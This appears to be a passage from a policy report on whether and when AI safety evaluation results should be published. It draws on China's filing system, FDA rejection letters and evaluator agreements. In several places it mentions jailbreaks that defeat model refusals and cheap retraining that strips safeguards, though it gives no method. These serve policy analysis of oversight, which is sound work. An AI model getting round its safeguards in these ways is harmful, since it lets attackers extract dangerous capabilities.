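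An overall pass can also hide a serious weakness in one area. If the banks hold the minimum number of questions on terrorism, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and the 300 questions that the model should refuse will include about 12. A model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would still pass, with scores of about 97.5% and 96%.

The developer builds the question banks, and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training. If a developer used the same questions for training and testing, its own score would mean very little. The regulators' separate tests are therefore the more important evidence, but the Guangzhou guide does not say how many questions officials ask or where they get them.

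The standard mainly covers what a model writes, and none of its 31 risks is a dangerous ability such as hacking. A model that can break into hospital networks might lose marks for an answer containing illegal content, but the standard does not require anyone to test whether it can carry out such an attack. A filing number therefore does not show whether a model has that ability.

### What the public sees

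The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September–October 2026* (2026) reports that 133 more services completed filing in those two months, bringing the total to 1,245 by October 31. Local offices had also registered 955 apps that use filed models. The number of filed services was 302 at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

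The list names each approved service and the organisation behind it. The announcement contains no scores, failures or reasons. It also leaves out how many services applied, so outsiders cannot work out a failure rate. Under a separate filing rule for algorithms, companies publish a short account of how an algorithm works and what it is for, but no test results.

Regulators do publish some enforcement totals. Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that in July the CAC announced action against more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products in the first phase of a campaign. That figure does not measure how many services failed the test before launch.

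A business can still use the list to check that its supplier has been through the process. Apps already on the market must display the name and number of the filed model they use, so a public chatbot that shows no number may well be operating illegally.

If a model is not yet on the market, readers can infer almost nothing from its absence from the list. Regulators may have refused it, the developer may be correcting a failure, or the application may be pending. In February 2026 Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Publication adds a further delay, since a service approved on September 1 would not have appeared in the national announcement until November 20. The developer may also never have applied, perhaps because it serves only foreign customers or uses the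 model internally, neither of which requires filing.

Readers also cannot tell how well an entry describes the current product. Under the standard, developers are to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. But the CAC recorded a change to only one service's filing in September and October, when more than 1,100 services were already listed. Developers update their models often, so many of the listed services have probably changed since officials tested them.

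### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights without running a service probably falls outside the rule. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI but do not offer it as a service to the public in mainland China. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Balance and Development*, note that the government added this exemption after public comments on its draft, greatly reducing the burden on model builders. The standard describes a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programming interface, "etc." A file of weights generates nothing until somebody runs it, so uploading one is most naturally read as not offering a service, although the "etc." gives regulators some room to disagree.

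Peking University's *Registration Form for Campus Large-Model Projects* (2026) fits this reading. Staff use it to state whether the model they are building on is free and open source and, separately, whether anyone has filed it, and they may answer "No" to the second question.

The rule therefore covers the chatbot but probably not the downloadable weights, which, unlike the chatbot, can't be withdrawn after release. A developer such as DeepSeek also runs a chatbot in China, so regulators will normally test some version of its model. But the Interim Measures do not appear to require it to wait for the result before uploading the weights. The approved chatbot may also depend on filters that the download doesn't include.

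### What developers and institutes publish voluntarily

Some Chinese organisations have published much more than the regulator. In September 2025, DeepSeek included safety results in a paper in the journal *Nature* on its open-weight model R1. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when combined with DeepSeek's external filtering system. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce dangerous instructions and that further training could remove its protections. The American testing centre's finding that a common jailbreak worked on a later version of R1 is consistent with that warning. But the paper came out eight months after the model's release, too late to help people decide whether to download R1 when it first became available.

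The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a broader assessment in July 2025 covering dangers largely missing from the national standard, including hacking, biological and chemical misuse, and self-replication. None of the tested models crossed the "red lines" that mark intolerable risk, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had reached the lower "yellow line" in biology and chemistry.

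These publications suggest that disclosing results is also workable in China. But publication is voluntary, so a company with worse results can withhold them.

### The case for the design, and against it

Officials explain the system mainly as a way to promote AI while controlling it. *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs* (Zhou, 2026) reports a November 3 briefing by Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Wang said regulation has to suit a technology that is new, changes quickly and reaches many industries. He wanted predictable requirements and guidance that helps companies comply at lower cost. Beijing already offers applicants one-on-one help.

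This explains why a service that fails gets private advice and another attempt, but Wang gave no reason for keeping scores secret after approval. The best argument for not publishing failures is that the public doesn't need a warning about a chatbot it cannot use. A Chinese service that fails should never reach the public in that state, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already on sale when the joint report on its safeguards came out.

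That argument does not apply to a service that barely passes, or to one whose weights are already online. It also depends on officials having tested well, which outsiders cannot check. In a note to its translation of the standard, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements, given fierce competition and how quickly companies release new models. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard. Such involvement is common, but without published scores outsiders cannot judge whether these companies wrote a test that is easy for them to pass.

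Local governments may also want services to pass. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's 30% share of filed models as an industrial achievement. The one-on-one help may make those models safer or mostly teach companies how to pass the tests.

The political content of the test makes a bare approval even harder to interpret. The standard lists harming "the national image" as a risk, so a model may pass partly because it avoids criticising the government. The American centre counted repeating Communist Party narratives against DeepSeek's models, so the same answer could help a model in the Chinese test and count against it in the American one. If regulators published a score for each risk, readers could distinguish political compliance from protection against violence or fraud.

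### The changes announced in November 2026

China has no single national law on AI (Caixin, *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation*, 2026). At the November briefing, Wang promised faster work on one, along with safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. Such standards could apply to open-weight models before anyone offers them as a service, but he did not say they would.

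Wang also said the government would push developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities. The Chinese verb he used for incidents means reporting to a higher authority, while the one for risks can include telling the public. He did not specify who would receive the disclosures or mention publishing the results of pre-launch tests. He wanted government departments to accept one another's regulatory findings, which could give more officials access to the results without making them public.

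He also called for countries to work together on vulnerability notices and risk warnings, according to Sina Finance's *AI Safety Challenges Need All Countries to Face Them Together* (2026). A foreign government could do little with a list of approved services, because it would need to know which model was dangerous and what the model could do, and Chinese regulators do not publish either.

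## Drug rejection letters: what happened when they were secret and when they were published

Chinese regulators tell a developer privately why its service failed, and for decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did much the same with drug companies. The FDA reviews a drug before anyone can sell it. When it cannot approve an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter", which lists the deficiencies and may recommend how to fix them. The FDA kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, but in 2025 it began publishing them.

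A drug rejection letter resembles an adverse finding about an unreleased AI model. A government body writes it about a product the public can't yet buy, using information the company wants to keep from rivals, and the company often hopes to fix the problem and try again. The FDA first kept these letters secret and later published them, so the two policies can also be compared within the same industry. Its secrecy was unusual, since the European drug regulator already had to publish its reasons, as Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) points out.

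### What companies told the public

While the letters were secret, outsiders mostly had to rely on the company's press release. Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, and five colleagues could read both. Their 2015 paper, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, covered all 61 applications that first received a rejection letter from the FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. They split each letter and any press release about it into statements, sorted these into 64 topics, and checked which ones matched.

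| What the letters contained | Number | Disclosed in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements of deficiencies | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release for 11 letters (18%), and for another 13 they issued one that matched nothing in the letter. In about two cases in five, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a company press release. The reasons were seldom trivial, since 87% of the letters raised concerns about safety, efficacy or both.

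The count gives a minor query the same weight as a finding that patients died. Companies could fairly leave out many of the 687 statements, but leaving out the deaths is much harder to excuse. The researchers also worked for the FDA, which the comparison makes look good, and no outsider could repeat the matching while the letters were secret. Lurie now runs an advocacy group and still argues for disclosure, most recently in Ulrich and Lurie's *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025).

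### Whether silence gives the bad news away

Some economists would expect secrecy to matter less than this. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a seller that can prove its product's quality will reveal it, because buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality.

Suppose five developers each test their model's refusals 20 times. The refusals fail 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 times, and the worst result belongs to a model that can break into hospital networks. Buyers know that all five developers ran the test and what the results were, but not which developer got which. If every developer stays silent, buyers assume that each had the average, 10 failures, so the developers with 2 and 6 gain by publishing. Buyers then assume that each silent developer had 14 failures, the average of the remaining three, so the developer with 10 publishes too. That raises the average to 16, and the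 developer with 14 publishes. Only the hospital model's developer is still silent, and buyers correctly infer that it had 18 failures, even though no rule required any developer to publish.

The argument fails if buyers don't know who ran the test. Suppose there are also five developers that never tested their models, and that those models would also average 10 failures. Buyers can't tell these developers from ones that are hiding their results. If the developers with 14 and 18 failures stay silent too, the average for the silent group is (5 × 10 + 14 + 18) ÷ 7, or about 11.7. Neither gains by publishing, and buyers assume the hospital model is only slightly worse than average.

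The rejection letters test the theory under fairly favorable conditions, because investors in a drug company usually know that it has applied and roughly when to expect a decision. Companies announced most rejections, as the theory predicts. But they left out most of the reasons, because outsiders who know a letter exists still don't know whether it mentions deaths. A company without such a problem can try to stand out by saying so. When the FDA rejected Galderma's competitor to Botox in 2026, the company told investors that none of the agency's concerns were about safety or efficacy. Lurie's figures suggest that too few companies did this, or too few investors noticed which ones hadn't, to force the others to disclose their reasons.

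Companies disclosed even less when outsiders had less reason to expect news. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) studied refusals that come earlier in the process, when the FDA declines to begin a full review. Companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them, whereas they issued press releases about 50 of Lurie's 61 rejections. The difference fits the example with untested developers, but the two studies cover different decisions, and companies may also have thought an early refusal less newsworthy.

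People also seem too trusting when they know someone is withholding a result. In a laboratory game, the economists Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) gave one player a secret number, which that player could either reveal truthfully or withhold, and asked another player to guess it. Players mostly withheld low numbers, but the guessers often didn't assume that a withheld number was low unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes.

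CAISI has counted "more than 40" evaluations but has not listed them, so buyers are in the position of the second example. Publishing the names of the tested models and the dates would make silence more informative at very little risk. But this would not be enough if readers assumed that a listed model had passed, as Charnock and colleagues fear.

### What changed when the FDA published

In its first release, on July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters for drugs it had since approved, and called this "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler (2025) point out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that the vast majority of the letters were already public in the agency's approval files.

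The real change came on September 4, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly after sending them. It removed trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but left in the companies' names. In contrast, when UK AISI published its first results in May 2024, it released scores but hid the names.

Publication has probably made companies more candid. In *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, analysts told BioSpace that companies now give more detail about rejections because the letter would soon contradict a misleading account. Disc Medicine published its rejection letter when it announced the rejection in February 2026. PharmaVoice describes a case from that July in which Ascelia Pharma first said only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and documentation for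 its MRI contrast drug. Days after the letter appeared, the company issued a fuller account and disputed the agency's claim that its second reading of the scans might have been biased.

These are impressions and single cases. One of the analysts told BioSpace that she had not seen a formal study of the policy's effect, and nobody appears to have repeated Lurie's comparison on the published letters. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) applies some of Lurie's percentages to the letters released in 2025, but those percentages come from the older sample.

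Heavy redaction can leave a published letter nearly useless. According to PharmaVoice, whole sections of one letter in the July 2026 batch were unreadable. Galderma's letter revealed little except that an inspection had found deficiencies at its factory, and the company's own announcement gave more detail.

Redaction is also a lot of work. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, spoke in favour of publishing the letters at his confirmation hearing but decided against it in office. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, he later explained that the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact them, not industry's objections. CAISI has a small budget and might have the same difficulty, though it would have far fewer documents to prepare.

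### The companies' objections

On April 20, 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of a drug company it did not name. According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), the firm argued that releasing the rejection letters breaks federal law and the agency's own rules, and that competitors can use them to avoid mistakes that the applicant spent months and a great deal of money discovering. The FDA had promoted much the same effect as a benefit, saying that other companies could avoid common missteps and bring treatments to patients sooner.

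The petition's best evidence is that at least 36 of the 127 letters about unapproved drugs in the FDA's database revealed an application that had not been public. An FDA regulation forbids disclosing such applications, as Jungman (2025) explains in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics*. The complaint that the FDA published confidential details is more doubtful. The petition points to four letters in particular, but Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency* argues that none of the petition's examples makes sense.

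At a minimum, the petition asks the FDA to show a company the proposed text and let it object before publication. Another company, Capricor, complained that the FDA had published its letter without warning and had misread its data. The request is reasonable, because advance notice would let a company correct a factual error or prepare a reply without necessarily giving it a veto.

The policy has been unstable ever since. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reports that the FDA stopped publishing new letters in April, confirmed the pause in July, and then released 14 letters on July 10. The agency said more would follow, but Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reports that it appeared to have paused again by November 12. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed the policy, had left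 in May. CAISI's reports stopped just as easily because neither body had a firm legal duty to publish.

### What US law protects once an agency has it

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, which is also the basis of the suit over the secret AI testing framework. The act's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that it obtained "from a person" and that is privileged or confidential.

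The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. Lower courts had long asked whether disclosure would cause a business substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy, and it left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

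An AI developer that gives CAISI its architecture or training data under a nondisclosure agreement would easily satisfy this test. The 18 failed refusals are different because government staff produced that result. Courts have generally held that information an agency creates was not obtained "from a person", unless publishing it would reveal what the company supplied. A developer could reply that the testers saw the failures only because it lent them the model in confidence. Still, its claim looks weaker than a drug company's, because the FDA's criticisms mostly concern trials the drug company ran and paid for. The title of Kroetsch (2026), *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, captures the underlying dispute over whether a company that owns its data also owns the government's opinion of them.

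Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, however, makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's confidential information without legal authority, and an employee who does so can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The federal appeals court in Washington has held that the act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. An agency that wants to publish such information therefore needs a statute or a valid regulation that authorises it.

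This helps explain why Makary asked Congress for explicit permission to publish the letters. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* that the FDA also planned a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential.

Publishing a trade secret can also oblige the government to pay for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered health and safety data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. It held that a trade secret can be property and that disclosing it can be a "taking", for which the Constitution requires compensation. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

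| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The agency could disclose much of the data | No |

The government can therefore avoid most of this problem by announcing its publication rules before developers submit anything. A company that then chooses to take part would have little basis for claiming that it expected secrecy. Executive Order 14409 instead offers developers confidentiality and nondisclosure from the start. If a later government published trade secrets collected under those terms, it might have to pay the developers for them, although it could change the terms for future models.

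### Bad news and trust

A regulator might also keep bad news quiet to avoid alarming people. The best evidence on this comes from vaccines. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2021) ran preregistered experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Some were vague and reassuring, while others openly described either good or bad features.

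Readers who learned about the drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust and made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

Admitting uncertainty also seems to do little harm to trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a number reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while vague verbal warnings that the number was uncertain reduced trust more. An evaluator can therefore probably publish a margin of error with its scores without losing much credibility.

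Non-experimental evidence points the same way but is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 265 blamed scientists' and politicians' communication for making them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt key information was missing. People who already distrusted the vaccines may have given this explanation because it sounds respectable, and a survey cannot show what they would have thought if officials had been more open.

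Petersen's experiments are also limited because they measured what people said right after reading a short text, not whether they got vaccinated or still trusted the authorities a year later. Nobody can be sure people would react the same way to a report on an AI model, which they may use every day without ever having to decide whether it is safe.

If the pattern holds for AI evaluations, evaluators have a stronger reason to be open than health authorities do. A health authority wants people to take the vaccine as well as trust it, so it loses something when openness puts them off vaccination. An evaluator has no product to promote, so it would gain trust while the developer lost customers. Developers can therefore be expected to object.

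### Where drugs and AI models differ

The comparison with AI evaluations is least reliable for information that could help someone cause harm. FDA staff redact letters mainly to protect the company's secrets. The remaining text, such as a statement that more treated patients died or that the people reading the scans may have been biased, is very unlikely to help anyone hurt others.

The same method would fail badly on the hospital model. A flaw in another company's remote-access program is not the developer's trade secret, and the wording that gets past the model's refusals may not be one either, so an editor who removed only trade secrets might publish the two most dangerous facts in the report. An AI evaluator therefore needs a separate security review before publication. Outsiders will also find these redactions harder to contest, because an expert can often judge from context whether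 a missing passage about a drug factory matters but cannot tell what a missing passage about an attack contained.

A rejected drug stays off the American market, so keeping the rejection letter secret mostly harms investors, other researchers and patients deciding whether to join a trial. Some rejected drugs are sold abroad, though, as Galderma's was in more than 20 countries. An American AI developer can usually release its model despite an adverse finding, so its customers need the evaluation results more than most patients need rejection letters.

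Drug companies need FDA approval to sell in the United States, so they will keep applying whether or not the agency publishes their rejection letters. Their behaviour shows little about whether AI developers would abandon voluntary tests if the results were published. It is a better guide to how developers would behave in the EU, where the AI Office can demand access.

Finally, competitors can use published results differently in the two industries. A drug company that reads why the FDA rejected a rival's trial can design a better one, which helps patients, but AI developers can game a test if they see the exact questions a rival's model failed.

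## Who should see an adverse finding, and in what order

The FDA could start and stop publishing rejection letters almost at will. For AI evaluations, researchers, evaluators and developers have proposed terms that would settle more about publication before there is a bad result. The proposals mostly cover what a report should contain and whether the developer can veto it. They largely leave open who should hear about a bad result first, and how soon.

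### What the reporting standards require

The most detailed standard is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 for question sets in chemistry and biology. It has 28 criteria, and a grader awards a full point, half a point or nothing for each. To score well, a developer must state which result would have shown that the model lacked the dangerous ability, and whether it chose that cut-off before running the test. It must also disclose which safeguards were on, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what they meant.

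McCaslin and colleagues include an example of a well-redacted test question. It omits the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but shows how many steps the editor removed, roughly how long they were, and that the question was of about average difficulty. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from this version, though it gives attackers almost no useful information.

A STREAM grade measures only the reporting, so a poor test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully. The standard also sets no deadline. Consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies probably made it more practical, but commenting on a draft doesn't commit them to following it.

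Government evaluators take a similar position. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain why they built a test and which risk it addresses. UK AISI summarises the Canadian position as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", which means withholding dangerous test questions and jailbreak methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, is more guarded. It says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate", so a developer would decide whether there is an outside finding to report at all.

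METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, made a broader proposal in June 2025. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, developers would share more about their models' abilities, including those of models they never release. They could give the sensitive parts to a government body, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. METR accepted that such a duty might discourage developers from looking for risks.

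Hardly anyone in this debate wants to publish a working recipe for harm. They disagree about who gets to decide what counts as one.

### The terms evaluators have obtained

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models. The companies had no right to approve the report, though some of METR's earlier agreements had required approval. METR sent them a draft for notice one week before publication and made small corrections in response.

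The companies kept considerable control in other ways. Each could remove its own non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the pilot without the public hearing about it. METR was unusually candid in admitting that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. These admissions are a good reason not to rely on voluntary terms for a required evaluation.

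Later agreements went further. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI signed up four assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

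Apollo accepted a tighter rule for what it hears from staff. It can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions, but not that the system was off. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

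Evaluators have also tried to agree on minimum terms, so that a developer cannot pick the evaluator that accepts the weakest ones. According to METR's *Careers* page, METR contributed to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. AEF-1 covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency.

### Why open weights change the order

An adverse finding about an open-weight model has to go first to whoever can stop or postpone the upload, because attackers who download the model can exploit a weak safeguard for as long as they keep the file. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can still fix the safeguard after release, so learning of the weakness ten days late gives attackers ten extra days.

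OpenAI followed roughly this order with its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. In July it postponed the release to run more safety tests. It retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and had outside experts, including METR, review the method. The models came out on August 5. METR published its review in October, too late to inform the public before the release, but the people deciding whether to release the models already had the advice.

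Once a developer uploads an open-weight model, anyone can repeat the test, and the developer has little left to keep secret. Of the 15 evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, three, all on Chinese models that anyone could download, involved no help from the developer. METR published its reports on DeepSeek's V3 and R1 six to seven weeks after the models' release. The test result for an open-weight model might therefore stay secret for only a few weeks.

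Releasing a model weakens the case for hiding verdicts and scores much more than it weakens the case for hiding the model's test outputs. Anyone can download a model, but few people can run a good biology test, and a skilled tester's transcript could save an unskilled attacker months.

### A schedule for one model

Suppose a developer plans to upload a model's weights on day 30. On day 0 an evaluator confirms three findings.

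- **Biological ability.** With the model's help, 14 of 20 volunteers with basic laboratory training can plan a key step in producing a dangerous virus. With internet search alone, 6 of 20 can.
- **Weak safeguard.** The model refuses 19 of 20 dangerous biology requests. After testers retrain the weights for three hours, at a cost of $150, it refuses 1 of 20.
- **Software flaw.** The model has found an unknown flaw in a widely used file-transfer program and written a working attack.

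The schedule assumes a regulator that can postpone a release, as the European Commission probably can in urgent cases.

| Day | Biological ability | Weak safeguard | Software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer: verdict, scores, methods, outputs. Regulator: verdict, scores | Same | Program's maker and cyber-defence agency: the flaw and the attack. Developer and regulator: verdict |
| 2 | Government biologists: methods and outputs, in a secure room | Regulator's testers: methods, so that they can repeat the retraining | Maker confirms the flaw |
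| 7 | Developer's comments due | Same | No change |
| 10 | A few legislators and allied governments: verdict, scores | Same | Allied cyber-defence agencies: how to limit the danger until a patch exists |
| 14 | Regulator postpones the release | Same | Maker issues a patch. Public: severity, and advice to install it |
| 59 | No change | No change | Public: full technical account |
| 70 | Vetted researchers: methods, and access to a new version for retesting | Same | No change |
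| 83 | Public: verdict, scores and outline of methods for both versions | Same. Companies that will host the model: full methods | Public: that this model found the flaw |
| 90 | Developer uploads the weights if the new version passes | Same | No change |
| Trigger for publication | Seven days before release, at once if the weights leak, or day 365 if there is no release | Same | 45 days after a patch, day 90 without one, or 7 days after attackers start using the flaw |

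The biology and safeguard results must be reported together. A regulator that first hears only that the model refuses 19 of 20 dangerous requests might clear the release before learning that the refusals can be removed for $150. A hosted model with the same biological ability could be acceptable behind good filters, but anyone with $150 can get this model's ability.

The model's earliest release date depends on when users will have had time to patch the flaw. The software's maker issues a patch on day 14, so the usual 45 days for installing it end on day 59. If the model were uploaded on day 30, any attacker could use it to find the same flaw with 29 days of that period left. The model can still find other flaws after this one is patched, so software maintainers should be able to use it on their own code during the delay, as Project Glasswing's members did with Claude Mythos Preview.

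The developer spends days 14 to 70 training a new version without the most dangerous biology texts. Many developers would need longer than eight weeks, which would push back the later dates. Some evidence suggests that this kind of repair lasts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that filtering such texts out of a small model's training data helped it withstand up to 10,000 steps of later retraining on them, though the model could still use dangerous information that a user gave it.

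If somebody leaks the weights on day 5, most of the schedule no longer applies. The evaluator should publish the verdict and scores that day and alert the companies that make DNA to order, so they can screen orders more strictly. The cyber-defence agency should tell users to disconnect the file-transfer program, since no patch exists yet.

American regulators have no general power to postpone a release, apart from improvised orders like the one against Fable 5, so publication is the evaluator's only means of pressure. If the developer insists on releasing the model on day 30, the evaluator should publish the verdict on day 23. This would tell thieves a week early that the model is worth stealing, but they could download it for free on day 30 anyway.

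### How long the developer may comment

A week seems long enough, since the developer in this schedule has had the full results from day 0 and METR's pilot worked with a week's notice. Developers can fairly reply that a fault in the test software may look like a dangerous result, and that finding the fault can take more than a week. They can have more time if they postpone the upload by the same number of days, so that a slow reply delays only their own product.

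As with the drug letters, the developer should get a chance to correct errors and reply, but have no power over the conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR has defended a weaker rule for METR's report on GPT-5, which OpenAI reviewed before publication. Sato listed what OpenAI removed and maintained that none of it affected the conclusions or the tone. He thought such a review reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. A required pre-release evaluation is formal oversight, so his reasoning counts against giving the developer the power to remove material here.

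### Publication by default or case by case

The best argument for deciding case by case is that nobody can list every hazard in advance. A score that looks harmless now may later help attackers find the weakest model. But officials who decide this way can also keep deciding "not yet", as CAISI has done since June.

Clinical trials show that a reporting deadline can produce many results without being enforced, but can also leave many trials unreported. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 64% had reported results, but only 41% had done so on time. The government could have fined the sponsors that didn't comply, but it hadn't. Because the deadline was public, the researchers could count the missing trials.

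It is sensible to publish verdicts and scores by default and decide case by case whether to publish methods and outputs. Whoever extends a deadline should have to announce the extension, with a reason and a new date. Developers should not be allowed to withdraw from a test silently. METR might not have got four companies to join its pilot without allowing this, but legally required evaluations don't depend on volunteers.

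### Who rules on redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence a developer can remove while letting the conclusions stand. METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Other experts' opinions on the hidden evidence would be useful, because METR disclosed that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

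A summary can mislead even when nothing in it is blacked out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions can be accurate, but someone who read only the public one could easily have imagined 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Whoever decides on redactions should therefore compare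 the public summary with the full text.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the company's practice of letting evaluators see safety information that would help attackers or competitors, and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that the science of these risks is too young for this, and that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Anthropic's argument is stronger for computing budgets and training methods, which rivals could copy, but Cotra's is stronger for test results, because outsiders can't learn to tell a good test from a bad one if they see only the evaluator's opinion.

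None of the obvious candidates should decide alone what to withhold. The developer wants to protect its product, the evaluator wants to be invited back, and an official may want to please the president. It would be better to split the decision. The agency that would have to deal with an attack could rule on hazardous detail, and a reviewer with no stake in the company could rule on trade secrets within five working days. Everything not in dispute would come out on time, and neither of them could remove the verdict. Such reviewers would cost money and sometimes make mistakes. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. In those cases readers have to trust whoever approved the redaction, so it would be better if that person were independent.

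### Legislators and allied governments

Legislators need to know how often tests go badly and whether officials act on the results. They cannot fix a model, so they have no use for instructions on reproducing its failures. Public testimony works well for past events. On September 30, 2026, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

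A finding about an unreleased model should go to fewer people. Under the schedule, a few committee members from both parties get the verdict and scores in a closed briefing on day 10. Some would leak them, but the damage would be modest because the members would not have the methods or outputs. If no legislators knew about the finding, officials could ignore it until the weights were released without having to explain themselves to the legislature.

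Allied governments have a stronger claim to see an adverse finding when the model is open-weight, because people in every country can download it within hours. Their hospitals may also run the file-transfer program. An ally can prepare for a biological danger with only a verdict and a few scores, so the risk of theft is a fair reason not to send the model itself abroad, but not a reason to withhold those results.

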